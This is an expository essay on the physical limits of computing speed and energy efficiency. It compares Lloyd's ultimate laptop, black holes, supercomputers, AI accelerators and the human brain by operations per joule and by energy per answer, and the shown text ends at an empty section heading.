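Quantum mechanics limits how fast a computer can run, whereas the Landauer limit concerns only heat. A system with a given amount of energy can change its state only so many times per second. The ultimate laptop's speed of 5.4×10⁵⁰ operations per second comes from this limit. That speed depends on the energy the machine contains, which can be very different from the energy it uses up.

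### The bound on speed

To flip a bit, a machine has to pass from one physical state to another that a measurement can reliably tell apart from the first. Physicists call two such states orthogonal. In 1998 Margolus and Levitin, in *The maximum speed of dynamical evolution*, proved that a system with average energy E needs at least a time of πħ ÷ 2E to reach an orthogonal state. Here E is the energy above the ground state, the lowest energy the system can have, and ħ is 1.05×10⁻³⁴ joule-seconds. If every operation leads to an orthogonal state, then

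operations per second ≤ 2E ÷ πħ

The proof is short. A quantum state is a combination of energy levels, and each level oscillates at a rate proportional to its energy Eₙ. After a time t, the new state is orthogonal to the old one only if cos(Eₙt ÷ ħ) and sin(Eₙt ÷ ħ) both average to zero over the levels. For any x that is not negative,

cos x + (2 ÷ π) sin x ≥ 1 − (2 ÷ π) x

Setting x to Eₙt ÷ ħ and averaging over the levels makes the left side zero and the right side 1 − 2Et ÷ πħ. The right side therefore cannot be positive, so t is at least πħ ÷ 2E.

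Only a system that alternates between two states can reach this rate. One that runs through a long sequence of different states is at most half as fast. Margolus and Levitin therefore calculate that one extra joule can speed up a computer by at most about 3×10³³ operations per second, compared with 6×10³³ at the two-state rate.

Hans-Joachim Bremermann had proposed a similar limit in 1962. He combined Einstein's E = mc² with Heisenberg's uncertainty principle and got mc² ÷ h, where h is 2πħ. That is 1.36×10⁵⁰ bits per second per kilogram, exactly a quarter of the two-state rate.

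According to Lloyd's *Ultimate physical limits to computation*, the reasoning behind this earlier limit has several problems. Critics objected that it misinterpreted the uncertainty relation between energy and time, and that it ignored cases in which several states share the same energy. People often took the relation to mean that measuring an energy precisely takes a long time, which Yakir Aharonov and David Bohm showed to be a fallacy. It actually means that a state whose energy has a spread of ΔE takes at least πħ/(2ΔE) to evolve into an orthogonal state. This does not limit the speed of a machine with a fixed average energy, because the spread can be arbitrarily large. Margolus and Levitin solved this problem by deriving a limit from the average energy instead.

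For one kilogram, the calculation takes two lines:

E = mc² = 1 × (3.00×10⁸)² = 8.99×10¹⁶ joules

2 × 8.99×10¹⁶ ÷ (π × 1.05×10⁻³⁴) = 5.4×10⁵⁰ operations per second

The number of logic gates doesn't change the total number of operations per second, because dividing the same energy among a thousand gates makes each one a thousand times slower.

The calculation assumes that all of the mass is available as energy for computing. In an ordinary computer, nearly all of that energy is in the mass of the particles and is not used for logic. The ultimate laptop converts its matter into radiation, which fills one litre at 5.87×10⁸ K and stores about 2×10³¹ bits. Lloyd compares it to a thermonuclear explosion. A kilogram of ordinary matter with one bit on each atomic nucleus could perform about 10⁴⁰ operations per second.

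### Energy held and energy spent

The E in this formula is the energy a machine contains while it works, not the energy it turns into heat. A computer can use the same joule for one operation after another, much as a pendulum swings many times on one push. Lloyd describes a gate as taking energy from a battery and returning it after the operation. Gurses (2026), in *A technological capability scale for civilizations from the Kardashev and Barrow scales*, concludes that the bound sets no minimum on the energy turned into heat, because a reversible device can recover the energy it uses. Woods (2024), in *Quantum Frequential Computing*, also points out that a thousand gates need not take a thousand times the energy of one.

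*Thermodynamic Limits of Quantum Search* (2026) lists this bound and the Landauer limit as separate requirements. A device needs a minimum average energy to change state within a given time, even if the change produces no heat. For example, a device that held only 2.87×10⁻²¹ joules, the Landauer limit at room temperature, could flip up to 1.7×10¹³ times per second. If the flips were reversible and free of errors, it could in principle keep all of that energy.

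The human brain weighs about 1.4 kilograms, so the formula allows it 7.6×10⁵⁰ operations per second, more than it allows the laptop. The brain holds 1.3×10¹⁷ joules as mass but spends only 20 joules per second, and it thinks without using the energy in its mass.

The bound limits operations per second per joule, though writers sometimes quote it as a limit on operations per joule. Planck's constant h is in joule-seconds, so the rate 2E ÷ h is a number per second, and dividing it by E gives operations per second per joule. *Ultimate Intelligence Part II* (Özkural, 2015), a paper on the physical limits of machine learning, starts from this rate but omits the "per second", giving the limit on energy efficiency as 3.32×10³³ operations per joule. The arithmetic is also slightly off, since 2 ÷ h is 3.02×10³³.

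Getting from the bound to operations per joule takes one more quantity, the time each joule stays in the machine before leaving as heat. On average, this is the energy held divided by the power:

operations per joule = 6.04×10³³ × (energy held ÷ power)

Özkural's figure would be correct for a machine that ran at the two-state rate and kept each joule for about half a second. The same machine would do tens of millions of times more computation per joule if it kept its energy for a year, and far less if it lost the energy in a nanosecond.

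### What the ultimate laptop spends

If the laptop computed reversibly and never made a mistake, its logic would not have to dissipate any energy, and its operations per joule dissipated would have no upper limit. In practice it would make errors, and correcting an error means erasing a bit. At the laptop's temperature, each erasure releases at least 5.6×10⁻¹⁵ joules, about two million times the minimum at room temperature.

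All this heat has to leave through the surface. A one-litre cube has a surface of 0.06 square metres, and the radiator formula σT⁴ gives the most it can radiate:

power = 5.67×10⁻⁸ × (5.87×10⁸)⁴ × 0.06 = 4.04×10²⁶ watts

This matches Lloyd's figure and is about 5 per cent more than the output of the Sun. It allows 7.2×10⁴⁰ erasures per second, or one for every 7.5 billion operations, which Lloyd rounds to an error rate of one in 10¹⁰. The laptop has to take in as much power as it radiates, so it replaces all of its energy every 0.22 nanoseconds. Its efficiency is

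5.4×10⁵⁰ ÷ 4.04×10²⁶ = 1.3×10²⁴ operations per joule

This is about 200 million times the brain's 6.3×10¹⁵ synaptic events per joule, the highest of the brain counts above. It is 2.5 billion times lower than Özkural's supposed limit.

The result depends heavily on the assumed error rate. With one error in 10²⁰ operations, the same laptop would need only 3×10¹⁶ watts and do 1.8×10³⁴ operations per joule. Errors may also take more energy to remove than this calculation assumes. *Physical complexity and black hole quantum computers* (Reilly and Lloyd, 2025) includes the information about which operations went wrong. By its formula, the laptop could run at full speed on 4.04×10²⁶ watts only if it made no more than about one error in 300 billion operations, a rate at which each error accounts for roughly 40 bits.

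The calculation treats all of the radiated heat as lost, but because that heat is at 587 million degrees, an ideal engine could turn nearly all of it back into work. The engine would release only 2×10²⁰ watts at room temperature, which would raise the efficiency to about 2.6×10³⁰ operations per joule. The machine would no longer be laptop-sized, though, because the engine would need a spherical radiator 2.7 times as wide as Jupiter.

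### What a one-kilogram black hole spends

A signal takes about 10¹⁰ times as long to cross the laptop as a bit takes to flip, so the laptop suits problems that split into many independent parts. Compressing the machine shortens the distance signals must travel, and at the extreme it would become a black hole. A one-kilogram black hole would have a radius of 1.5×10⁻²⁷ metres and store 3.8×10¹⁶ bits, or about five million gigabytes. It would have the same energy as the laptop, and therefore the same raw rate of 5.4×10⁵⁰ operations per second.

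Black holes lose energy through Hawking radiation, and small ones lose it extremely fast. Lloyd estimates that this one would last about 10⁻¹⁹ seconds, enough for some 10³² operations. By then it has radiated its whole mass, so it has spent everything it held:

10³² ÷ 9×10¹⁶ ≈ 10¹⁵ operations per joule

| Machine (1 kg) | Raw rate (operations per second) | Average time a joule stays (seconds) | Power (watts) | Operations per joule |
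|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ultimate laptop | 5.4×10⁵⁰ | 2.2×10⁻¹⁰ | 4.0×10²⁶ | 1.3×10²⁴ |
| Black hole | 5.4×10⁵⁰ | 10⁻¹⁹ | 9×10³⁵ | about 10¹⁵ |

The laptop and the black hole have the same mass and speed, but the laptop does about a billion times as much computation per joule. The black hole's average power is more than two billion times the Sun's output.

Whether the black hole does more computation per joule than a brain depends on how the brain's computation is counted. Per joule, the black hole does about 20 times as many operations as the brain's 5×10¹³ FLOPs, but only a sixth as many as its 6.3×10¹⁵ synaptic events. The first comparison favors the black hole because it counts a FLOP as a single operation. At 320 logical operations per FLOP, the number of gates in a standard 8-bit multiplier, the brain would lead by a factor of about 15. The synaptic figure is high because it assumes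 500 events per second at each synapse. At one event per second, the black hole would lead by a factor of about 80.

The black hole's lifetime is also uncertain. A formula in Reilly and Lloyd gives 8×10⁻¹⁷ seconds for one kilogram, which would allow 5×10¹⁷ operations per joule and put the black hole ahead of the brain on all these counts. But that formula has no term for the number of kinds of particle that carry energy away. A one-kilogram hole would be at about 10²³ K, hot enough to emit every known kind, so the shorter lifetime is more realistic. In his earlier paper, Lloyd treats 10³² operations as an upper bound, because there may be more kinds of particle than he allows for.

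A slightly heavier black hole would also change the ranking, because lifetime and operations per joule both grow with the cube of the mass. A two-kilogram black hole would last eight times as long as a one-kilogram one and do about 8×10¹⁵ operations per joule, more than the highest brain figure. A ten-kilogram black hole would do about 10¹⁸.

### Whether anyone could control such machines

These figures assume that engineers can put the machine into an exact starting state, guide it through every step and shield it from its surroundings. Lloyd says this is certainly not possible at present. Some quantum computers flip individual bits at the speed limit, but only with the tiny energy of an atomic nucleus in a magnetic field. Their designers keep the energy low to control the parts precisely.

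A collision between heavy atomic nuclei in a particle accelerator is the closest thing to a high-energy computer that physicists can make. For nuclei of 100 protons and neutrons each, Lloyd estimates that a collision lasts about 10⁻²⁵ seconds, long enough for about 10⁴ operations on 10⁴ bits. The collision involves a few millionths of a joule, so it performs on the order of a billion operations per joule, even when the accelerator's own energy use is ignored. Today's supercomputers perform more floating-point operations per joule than that, although the collision runs at the quantum speed limit. The collision also cannot run any useful program.

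It is also hard to decide what counts as an operation. *On the Interpretation of Energy as the Rate of Quantum Computation* suggests that a system's energy is the rate of raw physical computing inside it. By that definition, a kilogram of sand computes as fast as the ultimate laptop if all of its mass counts as energy. A comparison with brains or chips needs a narrower definition that includes only operations that contribute to a result.

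To use a black hole as a computer, somebody would have to encode the program in the matter that forms it and read the answer from its radiation. This can work only if the radiation preserves information about what fell in. In 2000 Lloyd left the question of whether it does to a future theory of quantum gravity.

Reilly and Lloyd are more doubtful. They assume that the information comes out, but argue that programming a black hole may still be physically intractable, partly because the hole has little room to store records of errors. A one-kilogram hole would perform 10³² operations but can store only 3.8×10¹⁶ bits, so error records would fill it unless it made fewer than about one error in 10¹⁵ operations. This requirement is at least 100,000 times stricter than the laptop's.

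Reading the answer might be even harder. The radiation looks completely random until about half of the black hole's lifetime has passed, and after that somebody would have to measure all of it together, including the radiation emitted early on. Some physicists suspect that unscrambling it would be as hard as breaking a strong code. The figure of 10¹⁵ operations per joule excludes the energy for this decoding, which could far exceed the energy of the hole.

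### Whether energy limits computing speed at all

A system can obey the Margolus–Levitin bound without computing anything, for example by swinging between two states forever. Woods proved that a programmable computer could in theory come close to the bound, provided the system that applies its gates uses quantum effects. The computer's speed can then grow almost in proportion to its power, so its operations per joule would stay roughly constant. If that system doesn't use quantum effects, speed grows only with the square root of the power, as it does for the reversible machines above. Nobody has built a computer that uses quantum effects in this way, and Woods expects useful versions to be hard to build.

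A more basic objection is that computers may be able to exceed the supposed limit. The theorem restricts how often a system reaches an orthogonal state, so it restricts computing speed only if every logical operation produces such a state. *Fast quantum computation at arbitrarily low energy* (Jordan, 2017) describes a quantum computer in which not every operation does.

Jordan's machine consists of quantum bits that hold the data and a clock that keeps track of the steps. When the clock is at position 50, the data are in the state they should have after 50 gates. But the clock's position is a wave spread over about as many steps as the whole program contains. When the wave moves forward by one step, it still overlaps almost entirely with where it was before, so each gate changes the state of the whole machine only slightly.

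Jordan adds idle steps before and after the program, so that the wave starts before the first gate and ends after the last. The machine passes through only about three orthogonal states on the way, even if the program has a million gates. In one example, it gives the right result with a probability of at least 88 per cent. The exact time of each gate is very uncertain, but the uncertainties are linked, so the gates still act in the right order.

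With this design, the ratio of speed to energy grows in proportion to the length of the program, without bound. *Computing with a single qubit faster than the computation quantum speed limit* (Sinitsyn, 2017) describes a smaller example, in which one quantum bit solves a problem faster than the limit would allow a classical machine to. This method also uses states that are not fully distinguishable.

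Jordan does not conclude that computers could be infinitely fast. His machine would need ever stronger forces between its parts to speed up without limit at a fixed energy, and nobody knows whether it could be made to tolerate noise. Other laws of physics may also limit computing speed. Two quantum bits cannot interact faster than a signal can travel between them, so a maximum density of bits would imply a maximum speed. *Quantum speed limits* (2017), a review of the field, cites Jordan's point that energy alone does not determine how fast a computer can run.

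The limit of 5.4×10⁵⁰ operations per second for one kilogram therefore holds only if each operation leads to a fully distinguishable state. Jordan's result matters less for the laptop's operations per joule, because the laptop uses its energy to erase errors. A faster version with the same error rate and temperature would need proportionally more power.

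## Measuring today's computers and AI models on the same scale

The brain does hundreds of times as much computation per joule as the fastest supercomputers, but those machines are ranked on 64-bit scientific work. AI models run mostly on accelerators, chips that specialise in multiplying large tables of low-precision numbers, and these come much closer to the brain's efficiency. AI models also do some of the same jobs as people, such as answering questions, so we can compare the energy each uses per finished answer without deciding what counts as an operation inside a brain.

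### Accelerators and synapses

*More than MACs* treats one synaptic event as equivalent to one multiplication in an artificial neural network. *More than MACs* assumes between 10¹⁴ and 10¹⁵ synapses, each with 0.7 events per second, and a power of 20 watts:

0.7 × 10¹⁴ ÷ 20 = 3.5×10¹² operations per joule

0.7 × 10¹⁵ ÷ 20 = 3.5×10¹³ operations per joule

The tenfold range comes entirely from uncertainty about the number of synapses. The review compares this range with 170 accelerators from a public survey of chips' speed and power. Most fall below even the lower end of the range, but some that use 4-bit or 8-bit integers approach or exceed it. Within a decade, a digital multiplication could take as little energy as a synaptic event if current trends continue.

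Chip makers count a multiplication and the addition that follows it as two operations. A synapse's signal also adds to the total in the receiving neuron, so counting the same way would put the brain's range at 7×10¹² to 7×10¹³ FLOPs per joule. The 5×10¹³ from Carlsmith's estimate falls within that range.

The table shows four accelerators on the market in 2026. NVIDIA publishes the speeds of its Rubin chip, and Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's Vera Rubin platform in depth* puts its power at roughly 1,800 watts. The speeds of the other three chips and the power estimates for Google's and Amazon's come from heise online's *Microsoft Azure*. For Maia 200, the table uses the 750 watts given in Microsoft's *Maia 200*. Using heise online's figure of 880 watts would lower Maia's results by 15 per cent.

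| Accelerator | Power (watts) | 16-bit (10¹² FLOPs per joule) | 8-bit (10¹² FLOPs per joule) | 4-bit (10¹² FLOPs per joule) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google TPU v7 | 1,000 | 2.3 | 4.6 | not listed |
| NVIDIA Rubin | 1,800 | 2.2 | 9.7 | 19 |
| Microsoft Maia 200 | 750 | 1.7 | 6.8 | 14 |
| Amazon Trainium 3 | 700 | 1.0 | 3.6 | 3.6 |

Google's chip narrowly leads at 16 bits but comes third at 8 bits. All four chips are below the brain's range at 16 bits, while Rubin and Maia are inside it at 4 bits. Rubin's maker advertises a 4-bit speed 43 per cent higher than the one used here, but that figure assumes the chip can skip some arithmetic because many of the numbers are zero.

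Numerical precision affects the comparison more than the choice of chip does. Rubin's 64-bit speed is about a thousandth of its 4-bit speed. If the brain performs 5×10¹³ FLOPs and Rubin draws full power at both precisions, the brain does about 2,700 times as much computation per joule as Rubin at 64 bits and 2.6 times as much at 4 bits. The 4-bit comparison is probably fairer, because *More than MACs* cites an estimate that the size of a synapse stores about 4.7 bits.

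### Peak speed and achieved speed

The table uses peak speeds, which a chip reaches only when its arithmetic units are never idle. *Instant GPU Efficiency Visibility at Fleet Scale* (Pedersen, Ahn and colleagues, 2026) describes a two-week review of large computer clusters at NVIDIA. Training jobs there averaged about 20 per cent of peak speed, well below the healthy range of 35 to 50 per cent. Only about a fifth of the work had any such measurement, and some measurements were wrong. One job on 288 chips was recorded at 54 per cent of peak, but hardware counters showed less than 26 per cent.

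If Rubin ran at 20 per cent of its peak speed while drawing full power, it would do 3.9×10¹² 4-bit FLOPs per joule, which is below the brain's range. The real figure would be somewhat higher, because a chip draws less power when idle. The brain's range needs no correction for running below peak, because it is already based on an average firing rate.

Chips often wait for data from memory. A language model has to read its weights every time it produces a token, and this can take longer than the arithmetic. SemiAnalysis' *B200 NVFP4 vs H200 FP8 on GLM-5* compared two generations of NVIDIA chips running the same model. At 8 bits, the newer chip delivered only 1.22 times the older chip's performance per dollar, because reading from memory was the bottleneck. Switching the newer chip to 4 bits improved its performance per dollar by a further factor of 2.4 to 3.1.

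### Energy per word and per answer

People talk at about 200 words per minute, so a brain running at 20 watts uses about 6 joules per word. *More than MACs* compares this with benchmarks of 12 language models, assuming two tokens per word, and finds that the models use clearly less. The result depends partly on the numerical precision the model runs at. *Position* (2026), a paper on measuring AI's energy use, lists about 3.5 joules per token at 16 bits and 1.2 at 4 bits for a chip serving eight requests at once. At two tokens per word, that is about 7 joules per word at 16 bits, slightly more than the brain uses, and 2.4 at 4 bits.

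Language models reach such low figures by batching, which means handling many users' requests together. The chip reads each weight from memory once and uses it for the whole batch. If k is the energy for reading the weights, m is the extra energy for each request, and b is the number of requests in the batch, then

energy per request = m + k ÷ b

Saad-Falcon, Narayan and colleagues (2025), in *Intelligence per Watt*, measured the effect of batching on a model with 8 billion parameters running on an NVIDIA B200 chip. Each request took 6,449 joules when processed alone and 548 joules in a batch of 64. Fitting the formula to these two results gives about 6,000 joules for k and 450 for m, so even an unlimited batch would save only another 17 per cent. A brain takes more than five minutes to use 6,449 joules and 27 seconds to use 548. It cannot answer 64 people at once, but it is efficient without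 doing so.

Companies rarely publish energy measurements from normal use, but Elsworth, Huang and colleagues (2025) found in *Measuring the environmental impact of delivering AI at Google Scale* that the median text prompt to Google's Gemini assistant used 0.24 watt-hours, or 864 joules. This includes the active accelerators, the host computers' processors and memory, idle machines on standby, cooling and power conversion. Counting mainly the active accelerators gave 0.10 watt-hours, or 360 joules. Neither figure includes training or the user's own device.

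The energy per prompt had fallen 33-fold in a year, so older estimates may be far too high for current systems. Estimates also depend on how the energy is measured. Elsworth and colleagues point out that two methods gave results that differed by a factor of six for the same model, Llama 3.1 with 70 billion parameters.

Longer tasks take more energy per token because a model reads stored data about every earlier token when it produces the next one. Pizzini Cavagna, Proia and colleagues (2026) modelled this in *The SIMPLE Law for Energy Cost of LLM Inference*, using measurements of 13 language models. They calculate that a typical request from an AI agent, which works through many steps and rereads long documents, takes 13 times the energy of an ordinary request. Reusing stored results for repeated text reduces this to 4.8 times.

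Extra reasoning has a similar effect. Letting a model write more tokens before it answers improves its accuracy, but beyond some point energy use grows faster than accuracy. Pizzini Cavagna and colleagues find that accuracy per joule peaks at a moderate amount of reasoning. At the extremes of a fourfold range of reasoning lengths, accuracy per joule was as low as a third of its peak.

### Accuracy per watt and accuracy per joule

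Energy per answer does not measure whether the answer is right. Saad-Falcon and colleagues proposed "intelligence per watt", which divides a model's accuracy by the average power the chip draws while answering. They used eight kinds of chip to test more than 20 language models small enough to run on a personal computer. The tests included 500,000 real chatbot prompts, 500,000 reasoning problems and about 38,000 exam questions. For the chatbot prompts, which have no single right answer, another AI model judged whether each reply was at least as good as a larger model's.

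The best small model of 2023 succeeded on 23 per cent of the questions, and the best of 2025 on 71 per cent. Accuracy per watt, with the best personal hardware of each year, rose 5.3-fold. Better accuracy accounts for a factor of 3.1, and the other factor of 1.7 comes only from the hardware's lower power, which fell from about 290 to 170 watts by the study's figures. Choosing the best small model for each question would raise the success rate to 89 per cent, but that would require predicting which model would get it right.

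Accuracy per watt says nothing about how long an answer takes. Energy is power multiplied by time, so

accuracy per joule = accuracy per watt ÷ time per answer

A slower machine can therefore have higher accuracy per watt but lower accuracy per joule. This happens when, for example, it takes ten times as long but its accuracy per watt is less than ten times as high. The table gives two examples from Saad-Falcon and colleagues, each comparing two machines that run the same model. The first task is a set of computer jobs done by typing commands, and the second is a set of ordinary questions.

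| Task and machine | Accuracy | Power (watts) | Time (seconds) | Energy (joules) | Accuracy per kilowatt | Correct answers per megajoule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computer jobs, Apple M4 Max | 37.5% | 295 | 22.3 | 6,580 | 1.3 | 57 |
| Computer jobs, eight NVIDIA H100s | 39.7% | 1,151 | 2.0 | 2,300 | 0.34 | 173 |
| Questions, iPhone 16 Pro | 38.0% | 9.5 | 36.8 | 350 | 40 | 1,090 |
| Questions, Apple M4 Max | 44.5% | 240 | 3.5 | 840 | 1.9 | 530 |

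On the computer jobs, the M4 Max has 3.7 times the accuracy per watt of the H100s but takes 11 times as long, so it gets only a third as many correct answers per joule. The iPhone takes about ten times as long as the M4 Max, but its accuracy per watt is so much higher that it still gets twice as many correct answers per joule. Saad-Falcon and colleagues give the iPhone's accuracy per kilowatt as 13.3, which does not match their figures for its accuracy and power.

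Accuracy per joule is the right measure when total energy use matters. Accuracy per watt is useful when power is limited, as in a phone that would overheat if it drew too much.

Popular comparisons between brains and AI often leave out how many people the AI serves. For example, Riaz's September 2026 article *Could brain-inspired computers run on the same amount of power* contrasts the brain's 20 watts with the "vast computing infrastructure" that AI can require, without accounting for the millions of people that infrastructure may be serving. *More than MACs* makes this objection to comparing a brain's power with a chip's, and uses joules per word instead.

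### One question under different accounting boundaries

Suppose a person can answer a question in 12 seconds, or about 40 spoken words, and Gemini answers it using the energy of its median prompt. Whether the person or Gemini uses less energy depends on which energy uses are counted.

The narrowest boundary for a person includes only the extra power used for concentrating, about one watt. The whole brain draws 20 watts and the body about 100. A wider boundary also includes growing up. Twenty years at 100 watts comes to 6.3×10¹⁰ joules, which adds 219 joules to each second of work if spread over a working life of 40 years at 2,000 hours a year. This includes only the energy used by the person's own body. A teacher shared among 20 pupils would add 5 watts per pupil during lessons, but heating the school could add much more.

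For the AI system, the equivalent of growing up is training. *More than MACs* puts the largest training runs at billions of watt-hours. Suppose a model takes 10 billion watt-hours to train and then answers 2.5 billion questions a day for a year, the daily number of ChatGPT queries that ETN's *Paljonko ChatGPT-kysely kuluttaa?*, a Finnish article, takes from the security company Surfshark. Training then adds

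10¹⁰ × 3,600 ÷ (2.5×10⁹ × 365) = 39 joules per answer

| Energy counted for the AI system | Energy counted for the person | AI system (joules) | Person, 12 seconds (joules) | Lower energy | Person's time for equal energy (seconds) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Active chips | Extra energy for concentrating | 360 | 12 | Person | 360 |
| Active chips | Whole brain | 360 | 240 | Person | 18 |
| Chips, servers, standby and cooling | Whole body | 864 | 1,200 | AI system | 8.6 |
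| All of these plus training | Body plus growing up | 903 | 3,800 | AI system | 2.8 |

The person uses less energy than the AI system under the two narrow boundaries but more under the two wide ones. Widening the boundary multiplies the person's energy use by more than 300 but the AI system's by only 2.5. For an answer that takes a person one minute, the AI system uses less energy than the whole brain, and the person uses less only if we count just the energy spent on concentrating.

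Counting energy broadly for one side and narrowly for the other can produce almost any result. If the count includes only the brain for the person but the full service and training for the AI, the person uses less energy on any answer they give in under 45 seconds. If it includes the person's body and upbringing but only the AI's active chips, the person has to answer in about one second to use less energy.

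The AI system's energy use is also uncertain. Public estimates for a ChatGPT query range from 0.3 to about 3 watt-hours, according to ETN. A person's whole body uses that much energy in 11 to 108 seconds. The figure for training energy per answer assumes heavy use. If the same model answered only a million questions before its owner replaced it, training would add 36 million joules to each answer, and a person would use far less energy to answer the same question.

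### The energy to raise a human

In an interview on 20 February 2026, OpenAI's head, Sam Altman, complained that critics compare the energy used to train an AI model with the energy a person needs to answer one question. According to The Indian Express' *‘Humans use lot of energy too’* (2026), he said that "it also takes a lot of energy to train a human", including 20 years of food and the evolution of the 100 billion people who have ever lived. He thought the fair comparison was the energy for one answer once the model is trained, and that AI had "probably" caught up on that basis.

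Complex's *OpenAI’s Sam Altman Defends AI’s Energy Costs* notes that Altman offered no source for this claim. In June 2025 he had put the average ChatGPT prompt at 0.34 watt-hours, but Elsworth and colleagues object that he didn't explain what the figure included. If it covers the whole service, a prompt takes as much energy as a human body uses in 12 seconds. His claim is then plausible for questions that take a person more than 12 seconds to answer, and wrong for quicker ones.

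TweakTown's *OpenAI boss says AI is energy efficient* objects that Altman seems to count a person's whole life but not the model's training. That would be inconsistent, but he could also have meant to leave out both the person's upbringing and the model's training. The figures above suggest that including training would not hurt his case for a heavily used model. A person uses about 17.5 million watt-hours in twenty years, so a training run of 10 billion watt-hours uses as much energy as raising about 570 people to age twenty. But a company can run many copies of the trained model at once, while each person has to grow up and learn separately.

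Evolution is harder to include. Language models learn from text that people wrote, so if human evolution counts towards a person's answer, it should count towards the model's too.

TweakTown also complains that the comparison makes people sound as if they exist only to complete tasks. A related problem with the energy accounting is that when an AI system answers a question for someone, that person goes on eating and thinking, so the 100 watts are not saved. Counting a whole body or a whole upbringing is useful for comparing how efficiently two systems turn energy into answers. An estimate of how much AI adds to the world's energy use should count the AI system's full consumption and subtract at most the energy the person would have used specifically for the task, such as the extra watt for concentrating or the electricity for a computer.

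## Ranking the machines by speed, mass and energy

The ultimate laptop is about 5×10³⁵ times as fast as a human brain, but it does only about 27 billion times as much computation per joule. The table compares both with the fastest supercomputer and four other hypothetical machines. The brain's speed is Carlsmith's estimate of 10¹⁵ FLOP/s. The 20-watt computer uses as much power as the brain and erases one bit per step at the Landauer limit for 300 K.

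| Machine | Unit counted | Raw rate (per second) | Power (watts) | Operations per joule | Place by speed | Place by energy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ultimate laptop | Logical operations | 5.4×10⁵⁰ | 4.0×10²⁶ | 1.3×10²⁴ | 1= | 1 |
| One-kilogram black hole | Logical operations | 5.4×10⁵⁰ | 9×10³⁵ | about 10¹⁵ | 1= | 5 |
| Solar computer at 2.73 K | Bit erasures | 1.5×10⁴⁹ | 3.8×10²⁶ | 3.8×10²² | 3 | 2 |
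| Solar computer at 300 K | Bit erasures | 1.3×10⁴⁷ | 3.8×10²⁶ | 3.3×10²⁰ | 4 | 4 |
| 20-watt computer at 300 K | Bit erasures | 7.0×10²¹ | 20 | 3.5×10²⁰ | 5 | 3 |
| LineShine | 64-bit FLOPs | 2.2×10¹⁸ | 4.2×10⁷ | 5.2×10¹⁰ | 6 | 7 |
| Human brain | FLOPs needed to match it | 10¹⁵ | 20 | 5×10¹³ | 7 | 6 |

LineShine ranks above the brain in speed but below it in computation per joule, because its power use exceeds the brain's by a larger factor than its speed does. Every other change in order between the two rankings has the same explanation.

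The black hole falls furthest when the machines are ranked by computation per joule. It is 37 times as fast as the cold solar computer and about 4,000 times as fast as the warm one, but it uses more than two billion times the power of either, so it ranks below both. It also drops below the 20-watt computer, because it is 29 orders of magnitude faster but uses almost 35 orders of magnitude more power. The laptop matches the black hole's speed with less than a billionth of the power, so it keeps first place alone.

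The 20-watt computer and the solar computer at 300 K swap places, but they are effectively tied in computation per joule. The solar computer is 1.8×10²⁵ times as fast and uses 1.9×10²⁵ times the power. The two ratios differ because the solar computer's power figure includes all of the sunlight, 5 per cent of which an ideal engine with surroundings at 300 K cannot use, while the 20 watts include only the power that reaches the computer.

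### Computation per kilogram

The reader who suggested normalising *The theoretical computational limit of the Solar System* for power pointed to Freitas's sentience quotient, but that measure divides by mass. Freitas (1984), in *Xenopsychology*, an article about alien minds, defined it as

sentience quotient = log₁₀ (bits per second ÷ kilograms)

Each extra point means ten times as many bits per second per kilogram. Freitas estimated that a human neuron has a mass of 10⁻¹⁰ kilograms and processes 1,000 to 3,000 bits per second, which gives humans a score of +13. The Cray-1, a supercomputer of the 1970s, scores about +9 and the Apple II home computer +5. A superconducting logic gate that weighs 10⁻¹² kilograms and processes 10¹¹ bits per second scores +23. Bremermann's quantum limit sets the top of the scale at +50. The bottom is −70, for a single neuron with the mass of the universe that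 takes the age of the universe to process one bit.

The human score depends heavily on which activity and mass are counted. *Xenology* (Freitas, 1979) gave humans only +10. It assumed 10¹⁰ neurons, each with 1,000 connections carrying 1,000 bits per second, for a total of 10¹⁶ bits per second. It then divided this by 10,000, because much of the brain's activity is redundant, and by the 100-kilogram mass of a whole body. The 1984 version left out the factor for connections, the correction for redundancy and the mass of the rest of the body, which together raised the score by three points. With a 1.4-kilogram brain and the counts used earlier for its internal activity, the score could range from +11, for the bits that spikes carry, to +17, for 500 events per second at every synapse.

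Mass and energy are linked through power per kilogram:

operations per joule = (operations per second per kilogram) ÷ (watts per kilogram)

Dividing a machine's operations per second per kilogram by its watts per kilogram cancels the mass and gives its operations per joule. The sentience quotient, which is the logarithm of the rate per kilogram, therefore equals the logarithm of operations per joule plus the logarithm of watts per kilogram.

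The next table applies this to the machines with a known or assumed mass, treating each operation as one bit. Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory's *El Cap Fun Facts* lists El Capitan at 1.3 million pounds, including its file system and infrastructure. Frontier has 74 cabinets of 4 tons each, according to Oak Ridge National Laboratory. The solar computer's assumed mass is that of the Earth, roughly the mass of a shell one centimetre thick at the Earth's distance from the Sun.

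| Machine | Mass (kg) | Operations per second per kg | Sentience quotient | Watts per kg | Operations per joule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human brain | 1.4 | 7.1×10¹⁴ | 14.9 | 14 | 5×10¹³ |
| Frontier | 2.7×10⁵ | 5.0×10¹² | 12.7 | 92 | 5.5×10¹⁰ |
| El Capitan | 5.9×10⁵ | 3.1×10¹² | 12.5 | 50 | 6.1×10¹⁰ |
| Solar computer at 300 K | 6.0×10²⁴ | 2.1×10²² | 22.3 | 64 | 3.3×10²⁰ |
| Ultimate laptop | 1 | 5.4×10⁵⁰ | 50.7 | 4.0×10²⁶ | 1.3×10²⁴ |
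| Black hole | 1 | 5.4×10⁵⁰ | 50.7 | 9×10³⁵ | about 10¹⁵ |

A brain uses 14 watts per kilogram, so its scores per kilogram and per joule differ by only 1.2 orders of magnitude. The supercomputers and the solar computer use 50 to 92 watts per kilogram, and their two scores differ by less than two orders. Ranking machines like these per kilogram therefore gives roughly the same order as ranking them per joule. Frontier is an exception, ranking above El Capitan per kilogram but below it per joule, though this may only be because Frontier's listed weight covers just its cabinets.

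The laptop uses 4×10²⁶ watts per kilogram, so its scores per kilogram and per joule are 26.6 orders of magnitude apart. It outperforms the brain by almost 36 orders of magnitude per kilogram, but by only ten per joule. The black hole has the same sentience quotient as the laptop but does about a billionth as much computation per joule.

Freitas's 1979 book explains that evolution should favour brains that process more information with less energy and less bulk, and defines the quotient in terms of the "mass-energy" a creature needs. But a machine's mass measures the energy it holds (E = mc²), not the energy it uses. The quotient therefore doesn't distinguish a machine that keeps its energy for years from one that loses it in 10⁻¹⁹ seconds.

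### Testing the places

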